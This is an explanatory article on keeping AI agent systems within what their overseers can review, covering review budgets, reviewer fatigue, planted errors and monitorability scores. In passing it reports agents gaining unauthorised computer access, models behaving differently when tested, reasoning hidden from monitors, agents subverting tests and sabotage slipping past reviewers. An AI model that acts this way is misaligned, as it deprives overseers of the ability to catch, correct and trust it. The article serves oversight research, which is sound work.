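# Limiting AI agent systems to what their overseers can evaluate

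## What does it mean to limit an agent to what its overseers can evaluate?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, such as running code, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Each step depends on what the last one produced. An agent system consists of one or more agents and their tools, permissions and communication channels. Its overseer judges the work and can correct or stop it. The overseer may be a person, another AI model, or a person who leaves most of the reading to an AI model. When an agent system does more than its overseer can judge, its designers can strengthen the overseer or restrict the system. Restricting the system means keeping its plans, reasoning, number of agents and amount of output within what the overseer can evaluate. A restricted system usually achieves less.

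Overseers need to look for failures such as mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Unsanctioned strategies were hypothetical until 2026. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how agents inside OpenAI worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to computers belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

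Much of what an overseer can read comes from the agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself while working towards an answer. It often shows why the agent acted as it did. Few people read this material in full. The usual reader is a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's reasoning or actions and flags problems. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that monitors are now the main form of oversight for the agents that AI developers run internally. Both people and monitors can review the material faster when it is legible, meaning that the overseer can easily follow the plan, the reasoning or the output.

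### Oversight as a budget

Restricting an agent system means ensuring that it doesn't need more review than its overseers can provide. That limit is their oversight capacity, which is the amount and difficulty of agent activity they can judge at a stated level of reliability.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this in print. It covers the use of AI to do AI research, and defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a research process needs and the oversight it gets. It defines oversight capacity as the expertise to understand the process and the resources to act on that understanding, such as staff time and monitoring tools. The paper distinguishes capacity from the oversight achieved, because a company can have enough capable reviewers and still skip the review to save time or money.

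Suppose a reviewer has 360 attentive minutes a day and needs 12 minutes to judge one item of agent work properly. The reviewer can then judge 30 items a day. If the agents produce 200, reviewing them all would take 2,400 minutes, nearly seven times what the reviewer has. The reviewer can keep up only when N × t ≤ T, where N is the number of items, t is the minutes needed per item and T is the minutes available. As long as the reviewer stays the same, there are three basic choices.

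The reviewer can check 30 of the 200 items, or 15%, and let the rest through. If the sample is random, a single dangerous item has an 85% chance of passing unseen. If ten items share a fault, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 81%. Random sampling is therefore a decent way to find faults that agents tend to repeat, but bad for stopping a particular action. Checking the 30 riskiest items would work better, but a person or system would first have to rank all 200, and that ranking also requires oversight.

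Cutting output to 30 items a day allows every item to be fully reviewed again, but it means losing 170 items a day. The remaining option is to make each item checkable in 1.8 minutes, so that all 200 can be produced and reviewed, provided the agents can do the work in such a simple form. The two approaches can also be combined, for instance by producing 60 items a day that each take six minutes to check.

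The time has to be saved by changing the items submitted for review. A reviewer who hurries through 200 unchanged items at 1.8 minutes each also finishes by evening, but judges them less reliably than at 12 minutes each. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the usual outcome as "approval fatigue", in which people who face one permission request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the conditions for meaningful review as usable evidence, time to assess it, authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome. Where these are missing, approval becomes largely formal. The paper's recommendation is similar to the budget idea. Nobody has to review every action, but safeguards such as bounded permissions should keep consequential activity "within assessable limits".

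### What uses up the budget

Five features of an agent system use up oversight capacity: the number of actions it takes, the length of its plans, the reasoning it does not show, the number of interacting agents, and the size of the output. In the example, more actions raise N, while the other features mostly raise t. Hidden reasoning can also make an item impossible to review, no matter how much time the reviewer has.

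Chan and colleagues point out that agents produce experiments, code and decisions faster than people do, which increases the volume of work to check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving every action as impossible once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. It recommends human decisions at defined points, which developers and deployers choose based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Agents that have proved reliable would face looser requirements.

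Long plans are also hard to evaluate because a step can look harmless alone and make sense only in light of a much later one. An agent asked to speed up a database might copy a table at step 3 for a reason that becomes clear only at step 40, so a reviewer has to judge the copy without knowing its purpose. Mitchell and colleagues note that each approval requires the overseer to keep in mind the agent's goals, plan, current state and earlier actions. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its written plan says. Designers can instead make agents plan less far ahead, as in MONA, a training method that rewards each step according to an overseer's judgement of it and ignores the eventual outcome.

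A model also does some of its reasoning in its internal numbers without writing it down, and an overseer can't recover that reasoning by spending more time reading. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 sets of questions without letting them write any working. Questions that models like GPT-5.5 got right half the time typically take a person about three minutes, and that figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The researchers treat it as a lower bound on the reasoning a model could do without revealing it in its chain of thought.

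When several agents work together, the overseer must follow what passes between them as well as what each one does. Five agents form 10 possible pairs and twenty form 190, though few systems use every link. Mitchell and colleagues describe pipelines of planners, executors and evaluators whose interaction can obscure critical information before anyone sees an output. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents that coordinate over time can drift from ordinary language towards more efficient formats that people cannot interpret without special tools. Efficiency alone is enough to cause this drift, even if no agent is trying to escape oversight, and the loss of readability can be gradual and go unnoticed. The same framework includes caps on the number of agents, to contain those that copy themselves without permission. Such a cap would also limit how much an overseer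 has to follow.

Size of output is the most familiar of the five to anyone who has reviewed a colleague's code. One finished item may be ten lines long or ten thousand. Google DeepMind noted in a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to use, that oversight of AI systems may be weaker than oversight of human staff if people have to review large volumes of AI-written code. Outside reviewers discussed this problem in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) and also objected that the safety case assumed oversight without giving evidence for it. The 17 software developers studied in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) delegated fairly small tasks, which made review after the fact easier and live monitoring optional. The paper mentions this as a limitation, and 12 of the 17 worked at one company, so the study is only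 weak evidence about the effect of task size.

A limit on one of these features can lead agents to increase another. Agents with a quota of 30 items a day can make every item ten times as large, which leaves the reviewer no better off. A useful limit has to keep down the total amount of review needed.

### Restricting the system and the alternatives to it

The problem in the example can also be solved without changing the agents, by strengthening the overseer. Seven reviewers could cover all 200 items, and one reviewer with good AI assistance might too. Research on this approach is called scalable oversight, the search for methods that help weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems.

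Mechanical checking does not require the overseer's judgement. If a computer can run tests that settle 170 of 200 items, a person need only look at the other 30. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injector pumps, which operate too quickly for people to supervise. Engineers define the limits beforehand and build them into the controller. This works because the system is simple and the engineers can formalise every situation in which the limits must apply. They can seldom do this for an agent that browses the web and writes its own programs, so mechanical checks usually cover only some properties of its work, and the overseer has to judge the rest.

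Limiting an agent is sometimes hard to distinguish from strengthening its overseer. Having a second model summarise the agent's work so that the reviewer needs 1.8 minutes strengthens the overseer, while requiring the agent to work in short, separately checkable pieces restricts the system. The difference matters because a summary can be wrong, and someone has to oversee the summariser.

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which prevents failures before or during operation, from oversight, which detects and remedies them afterwards or sets policy. In their terms, a restriction is a form of control. They also argue that oversight is meaningful only if the overseer understands the system well enough to detect its failures. Restriction is one way to keep that understanding possible. Today's standard model designs, for example, cannot carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing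 them down. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers, all else being equal, prefer designs that keep this property until researchers have equally good ways of reading a model's internal workings.

Limits on agents would be less necessary if overseers could evaluate more, and Chan and colleagues list reasons to hope they will. Automation could free researchers' time for oversight. AI systems leave far more extensive records of their work than people do, and they can be monitored continuously, which human staff would not accept. The need for oversight might also fall if more capable systems make fewer errors. But they also give reasons for doubt about each of these. Companies may use the freed time to build more capable models, or employ fewer researchers, and those who remain may lose the hands-on knowledge they need to spot errors. Mitchell and colleagues argue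 further that prolonged use of AI systems degrades the skills that oversight requires. If they are right, the 360 minutes and the 12 minutes in the example would both change for the worse as people delegate more.

The main objection to restriction is that effective oversight, even where feasible, can impose large costs on those who deploy agents and undermine agents' main benefit, their ability to work autonomously (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). O'Keefe and Winter take the opposite side on principle, arguing that advances in capability should not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. The strength of the case for restriction depends a good deal on whether oversight capacity will rise or fall without intervention.

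### The UK AI Security Institute's study of oversight

In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), AISI researchers Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues addressed that question by interviewing 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities, reviewing the literature and adding their own analysis. They concluded that current oversight rests on foundations that are likely to erode without intervention, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

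AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, divides what overseers can observe into four surfaces: a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it runs), its chain of thought (its written reasoning), its external actions (what it does to the outside world), and communication between AI systems. The researchers found more than twenty distinct ways oversight could degrade across these surfaces. Some are already visible, such as models recognising a test and behaving differently during it. Others depend on design choices developers have yet to make, such as replacing the text memories of current systems with numerical ones. Several could occur together, and some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties.

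AISI's summary describes existing oversight techniques as working largely well on today's systems. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, called present oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thought that overseers can usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave. The study rates the likelihood and severity of the main pathways only for the period before AI research is fully automated. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they are more informative about the direction of change than about its speed.

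The experts disagreed on several points that affect how much restriction is necessary. One was whether latent reasoning, which happens in a model's internal numbers and never appears as text, will replace written reasoning. If it does, overseers will lose their most informative signal, according to the study, and preferring designs that reason in text will become one of the more valuable restrictions available. Another was whether watching actions is enough to prevent harm when the developer can also block suspicious actions, undo them or make the model try again. Experts who think it is enough can tolerate unreadable reasoning, at least where harmful actions are easy to recognise, while those who doubt it want stronger evidence before deployment that the model's aims are sound.

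Experts disagreed about such evidence. They differed over what to conclude from honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave, because a model that recognises the staging may behave well only during the test. They also differed over whether a model that has learned in training to be honest and reason openly will keep doing so in real use.

The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has since grown quickly. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one of their results, described by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition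 student about 40 minutes. No model they had tested earlier got beyond problems that would take about six minutes. According to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI had already acknowledged that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, and said that it had not intended the change.

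## How much agent activity can a person review?

The rule N × t ≤ T suits a reviewer who works through finished items. Someone who supervises agents while they run must also deal with agents that stall, go wrong or ask for approval at times the supervisor doesn't choose. Researchers have studied this problem in robot supervision since the early 2000s. Their main measure is fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working effectively.

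### Fan-out

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), divided the time a robot stays usefully active after an instruction by the time a person must spend on it. A later version uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then needs to put it right:

FO = NT / IT + 1

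If an agent can run for 20 minutes unattended and then needs 5 minutes of attention, its fan-out, the number of such agents one person can manage, is 20 / 5 + 1 = 5. While the first agent runs for 20 minutes, the person spends 5 minutes on each of the four others, then returns to the first just as it needs attention.

That schedule has no slack. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) lists the formula's assumptions: requests come one at a time and get an immediate answer, the operator never sits idle while a vehicle needs help, and the operator always turns to the right vehicle. Real agents' requests overlap. In the example, each of the five agents needs attention 20% of the time. If those moments fall at random, two or more agents will need the person at once about 26% of the time, and none will about 33% of the time. The person cannot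 use the idle time to answer requests that have not yet arrived, so agents sometimes have to wait. Average workload does not show these delays. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning study, estimates that ten robots would occupy one operator for only 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting time.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting time (WT) to the formula, which becomes FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1. Five minutes of waiting would cut the fan-out in the example from 5 to 3. To measure waiting time, the researchers had twelve people each supervise four simulated drones on a strike mission in two half-hour sessions. One session contained 7 events that forced a change of plan and the other contained 13. Including waiting time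 reduced the number of drones that the formula predicted one person could handle by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator.

Most of the waiting, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, happened because the operator had not noticed that a drone needed help, rather than because of queues. Automation reduced the problem but did not remove it. The 36% fall came with the most automated software, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version showed upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough.

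Interaction time also grows with the number of robots because, as Olsen and Wood point out, the person has to look over all of them to decide which one needs help, and then recall what that one was doing. When they measured neglect time by letting simulated robots run without a user, the figures were too high, because real users stepped in early when they expected trouble or didn't trust the robot to cope. Measured fan-outs can be quite small. In a simulated search and rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 for robots that could not plan and 2.30 for robots that could.

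Developers who run several coding agents at once seem to settle on similar numbers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers and researchers within their own organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at a time, and most ran between two and four. They started extra sessions to fill the time while another agent worked (its neglect time). One participant could delegate across 20 sessions, but only for small, isolated issues.

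Long and colleagues then built a tool with a planning screen, a log and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers tried it on short coding tasks. On average, they completed tasks 63% faster and supervised one more agent at peak, but they reported no significant improvement in their sense of control or in how well they could redirect the agents. Fan-out is an incomplete measure of oversight because it estimates how many agents a person can keep busy, which is probably more than the number whose work that person can judge. A drone that circles uselessly has plainly stopped making progress, but a dashboard may show no problem with an agent that is working steadily towards a wrong answer.

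### Reviewer fatigue

Both fan-out and the budget rule assume that a minute of attention is equally useful all day. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens if it is not. The study uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test server. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 as actions to block. Turan deliberately weighted the set towards hard cases, including 54 ambiguous actions and 12 that look alarming but are harmless.

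Three simulated reviewers labelled the same actions. All were language models, one instructed to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe. Their majority verdict matched Turan's own label 74% of the time. How much activity a person can review depends on how reliable the review must be, and reliability is hard to state when reasonable reviewers disagree about which actions are dangerous.

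In the model, an automatic guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions at or above a threshold pause and go to the reviewer, a step known as escalation, and the rest go ahead. The guard was weak on this set. It could avoid missing any dangerous action only by escalating practically all the safe ones too, so a good deal depends on the reviewer. Turan gives the reviewer's reliability after l reviews as:

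r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25, and each review after that lowers reliability by two percentage points. At the 50th review, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. From the 65th onwards it stays at 0.2, so the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five. Average reliability over all 125 reviews is about 0.48.

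Turan ran the model at different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them. The dangerous actions were the 83 labelled as needing approval or blocking.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all go to the reviewer |
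|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At C = 25, the reviewer checks 64% of the actions, or 80 instead of 125. The guard wrongly allows some dangerous actions, but the reviewer is less tired when checking the rest, and fewer dangerous actions get through overall.

Turan assumed the shape, slope and floor of this fatigue curve rather than measuring them on people, and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption. If a reviewer tires this fast and the guard sorts actions better than chance, the safest escalation rate is almost bound to be below 100%. So the 64% is no guide to how a real team should set its threshold. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure: how reliable a fresh reviewer is, how many reviews it takes before reliability drops, and how quickly it drops.

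### Approval rates

On the first of these, the model seems to overestimate people. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve or refuse every action approved 40.3% of those seven. They had only 18 requests to review, well below the 25 over which Turan's middle reviewer never misses anything.

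A second group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then mostly said yes when the agent asked. A person approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

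The group that received fewer requests therefore did not make more careful decisions, which counts against the simplest version of the fatigue explanation. However, the groups also differed in other ways, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the number of requests. Some people may also have sincerely approved of things they had not asked for.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, about seven months, and uses evidence from real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the earliest and latest tenths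 of reviews. The people whose approval rates rose most also tended to have the largest drops in comments.

Reviewers might have learned that the agents' code was good. Yu and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they did not measure the code's quality and the agents received updates during the period. They do have some evidence that reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by people fell in the same projects. There is also some evidence that the work had not become easier, since the typical size of the agents' submissions did not shrink. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which they take as a sign of growing backlogs. On balance the data favour declining scrutiny, but confirming this would require a count of the faults that reviewers missed. A decline over months would also reflect habituation, so it would not show how much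 a reviewer tires in an afternoon.

Approval requests are often too numerous or too uninformative for users to review properly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions were approved automatically. Some users turn on a mode that allows every action because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 cases, the request gave the user too little information, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises everything in the script. Reviewing actions afterwards could partly compensate, but *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) finds that only 20% of the developers studied logged or audited what their agents had done. The same study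 proposes, as a hypothesis for future work, that developers look less closely as requests accumulate.

### Reading an agent's trace

A reviewer who wants more than the request can read the agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and actions, but traces are long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, was asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, leaving a log of 7,230 words. At 238 words a minute, an estimate of average adult reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, the log takes about half an hour to read once.

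*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well people find errors with such traces and whether a better display helps. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web for its user and shows its plan, steps and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Of the completed attempts, one of nine went wrong when the task was adding a pizza to an online basket, five of ten when it was collecting a website's tuna recipes, and ten of twelve when it was working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them got the right answer.

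The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They also took longest with the specification, at nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for each of the others. The summaries came with different tasks, so the comparison is loose. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows the agent's plan clearly but hides mistakes in carrying it out.

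In the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, linked each requirement to its evidence, and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four per display, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the ordinary one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds on average with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary one. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

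The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain in accuracy came from no longer rejecting correct answers. In terms of the budget, the new display lowered t, the minutes per item, but did not change participants' reliability at finding errors. With so few participants, the study could have missed a real improvement, and the five-minute target for each task may have limited how well some of them did.

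Checking only the final answer would take even less effort, but Passi and Singh show that it can miss errors. They observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speed and then averaging across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

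The same laboratory had a quick check for another task, classifying the leg movements of walking flies. The lead researcher plotted the movements of the left and right front legs over two seconds and looked at whether they alternated, as they must when a fly walks. If they did not, something earlier in the analysis had gone wrong. This replaced a good deal of reading, but it depended on the researcher knowing how flies walk, and it would not reveal an error that shifted every label by one video frame.

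### Skill loss among overseers

Mitchell and colleagues, whose position paper described approval fatigue, argue that people lose this kind of knowledge as they use the agents they need it to check. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983. Once a machine does the routine work, its operator gets less practice and loses touch with the situation. The operator must still handle the rare, difficult cases, which demand the most skill. People who delegate to AI agents likewise have fewer occasions to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or do the task themselves, and newcomers may never acquire the skill.

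Developers commonly train and evaluate models on signals from users, including approvals, which can create a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves confident, easily skimmed summaries, and if the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will produce more such summaries, even if no one intends it. Later overseers would then have weaker skills and face output that is harder to judge.

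Mitchell and colleagues support the argument with research on automation, research on the use of AI for tasks such as writing, and developers' own accounts. They have not measured how fast people lose the ability to oversee agents, and the size of the effect is unknown. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often in the middle of a multi-step plan. This explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it does not show that people get worse at overseeing them. Experience might also help. Passi and Singh think that repeated encounters with half-finished work can teach users where agents tend to fail.

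The remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose fall into six groups:

- Friction at important moments. Overseers might record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question about what would change their mind.
- Choices about which actions need a person. Agents could work freely within set bounds and present related changes together, after automatic checks.
- Monitoring of the overseers, for example by tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same.
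- Training, which includes doing the underlying task regularly without AI.
- Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks.
- Job design, so that overseers have the expertise they need, do not profit from approving, and have no targets that reward volume.

Some developers already do a version of the unaided practice. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) quotes one who periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". Most of these measures take time away from reviewing. If the reviewer with 360 attentive minutes a day spends 60 of them on unaided work, the daily limit falls from 30 items to 25. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much skill the hour preserves, which nobody has measured. Choosing which actions need human review is the exception, because it leaves less to review. It is also the measure closest to restricting the agents.

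*The Oversight Fallacy* reaches a similar conclusion about putting a "human in the loop", but its argument is more about institutions. Passi and Singh say that oversight requires knowing what the system can do, observing what it is doing, controlling it, and intervening in time. They think companies tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, but neglect the knowledge and observation that would make these useful. Users then take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Passi and Singh want the builders of agents to connect each part of an output to the steps behind it, and the organisations that deploy agents to provide staff time, rights to inspect records and authority to stop an agent.

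Passi co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Their difference in emphasis matters for setting limits. If overseers mainly lack time, information and authority, an organisation can supply these and let its agents do more. But if skills erode even among well-supported overseers, a limit that suits them now will be too high later, unless practice or better tools make up for the loss.

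### Planted errors

An organisation can test whether its reviewers still notice faults by inserting known errors into an agent's output. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries. A reviewer who misses several in a row could be given a break, a different task or retraining. Approval rates don't show whether reviewers are noticing faults, because they rise both when agents improve and when reviewers stop looking. Researchers at a 2025 seminar on human oversight likewise proposed judging oversight partly by whether people detect and override wrong outputs (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, *Challenges of Human Oversight*).

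Two studies amount to tests of this kind. People let through about 40% of the seven overreaching actions in Yan's study and 46% of the 24 wrong answers per display in the trace study. The tasks have little in common and the samples are small, but neither result supports the assumption that a person who looks at an item will catch what is wrong with it. Long and colleagues also cite a study of more than 100 developers in which most missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted.

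Planted errors also provide an estimate of the "stated level of reliability" in the definition of oversight capacity. Suppose the reviewer in the running example, at 12 minutes an item, catches 15 of 20 planted errors. The capacity is then 30 items a day at roughly 75% reliability, and a team that needs 95% has to allow more time per item, simplify the items or add a second check. With only 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 51% and 91%. Narrowing that range to about ten points either side of 75% takes around 72 planted errors, which would take the reviewer 864 minutes, or nearly two and a half days, to review. Planting one a day would use only a thirtieth of capacity, but the estimate would take 72 working days, and by then the reviewer may have changed.

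Another weakness of the method is that it measures only how well reviewers detect the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. The planted faults would also have to be about as subtle as real ones, and about as rare, because a reviewer who encounters a fault in every tenth item has more reason to stay alert than one who encounters a fault in every thousandth. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Managers could use the scores to evaluate staff, and reviewers could then learn to look for the planted faults.

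## How can the capacity of an AI monitor be measured?

Researchers can use planted errors to test AI monitors, just as they can to test people. They run an agent on tasks where they can establish what it did, show a monitor the record, and count how often the monitor judges the agent's actions correctly. Monitors don't tire, and developers can run many copies at once, so a test can include thousands of cases instead of a few dozen. The result still depends on which agent the monitor reads, and its practical value depends on whether people have time to follow up on the monitor's warnings.

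### Why monitorability belongs to a pair

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a given property of an agent's behavior. The paper gives the example of an agent that reasons openly and completely, but in French. Only a monitor that knows French can use that reasoning, so a monitorability figure depends on both the agent and the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper on training, treats monitorability as an intrinsic property of the agent's model. This shorthand works when the same monitor is used for every model, but a different monitor could produce different figures.

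The definition does not require the chain of thought to match everything that happens inside the model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that does a long multiplication and leaves out the step 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that knows some arithmetic can still follow the reasoning. Monitoring fails when the agent leaves out something the monitor needs, or when the monitor can't understand what the agent wrote.

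### The monitorability score

Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the monitored property, such as cheating, that the monitor flags. The true negative rate is the share of cases without the property that it does not flag.

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and doesn't flag 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags work at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, the most that guessing can achieve. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate but a true negative rate of zero, so it scores 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0.

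Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a poor substitute. If an agent cheats in 1% of tasks, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Another common measure, F1, combines the share of cheating that the monitor catches with the share of its flags that are right, but it changes with how often the agent cheats. A monitor that correctly judges 99% of the cheating and 99% of the honest work has an F1 of 0.99 if half the tasks involve cheating, but only about 0.66 if 1% do. The product of those two 99% rates is 0.98 in either case. Under F1, two agents that cheat at different rates would seem to differ in monitorability even if the monitor judged both equally well.

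However, the product does not distinguish missed cheating from false alarms. If the monitor in the first example instead caught 80% of the cheating and left 90% of the honest work alone, the product would still be 0.72, but the monitor would miss twice as many cases and raise half as many false alarms.

### Three types of test

Scoring a monitor requires knowing the right answer, which is difficult when the question is why an agent did something. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations based on three ways of establishing that answer.

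In an intervention evaluation, researchers change something in the agent's task and check whether its behaviour changes. In one example, they give an agent a multiple-choice question, sometimes adding a hint that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The monitor must judge whether the hint influenced the agent. The researchers tell the monitor that the agent saw the hint even when the agent didn't, so the monitor has to rely on what the agent wrote.

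An agent given the hint would sometimes have chosen D anyway. Suppose it picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers. A monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags at least that share. This threshold is lenient because the hint may account for more. If the agent follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, the hint caused 80 of the 85 points, and a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full marks.

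Chance can also distort these tests. With 30 runs for each version of a question, some hints seem to have an effect when they have none, and the monitor loses marks for missing an effect that isn't there. Guan and colleagues found that this caused a false drop in monitorability in a test of whether an agent deliberately underperforms. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to score the monitor.

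Process evaluations use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. In one, a muon, a short-lived particle, travels 1,000 metres during a lifetime of two millionths of a second, and the agent must calculate its speed. Experts identified three valid methods, such as using the Lorentz factor from special relativity. The answer is hard to guess, so an agent that gets it right has almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor looks for evidence of it. Wrong answers can't serve as negative cases, because the agent may have chosen a valid method and made an arithmetic error. The researchers therefore measure only the true positive rate. A monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score, so they check separately that their monitors reject examples written to be wrong.

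Outcome-property evaluations use results that reveal what the agent must have done. For example, if a coding task is impossible and the agent's program still passes the tests, the agent has subverted the tests. The monitor is not shown the test result and has to judge whether the agent misbehaved.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score from a different set of tests, MonitorBench. This score counts detections in hint-style tests but not false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get full marks. The paper's figures are therefore not comparable with those of Guan and colleagues.

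### Reading reasoning, reading actions and thinking for longer

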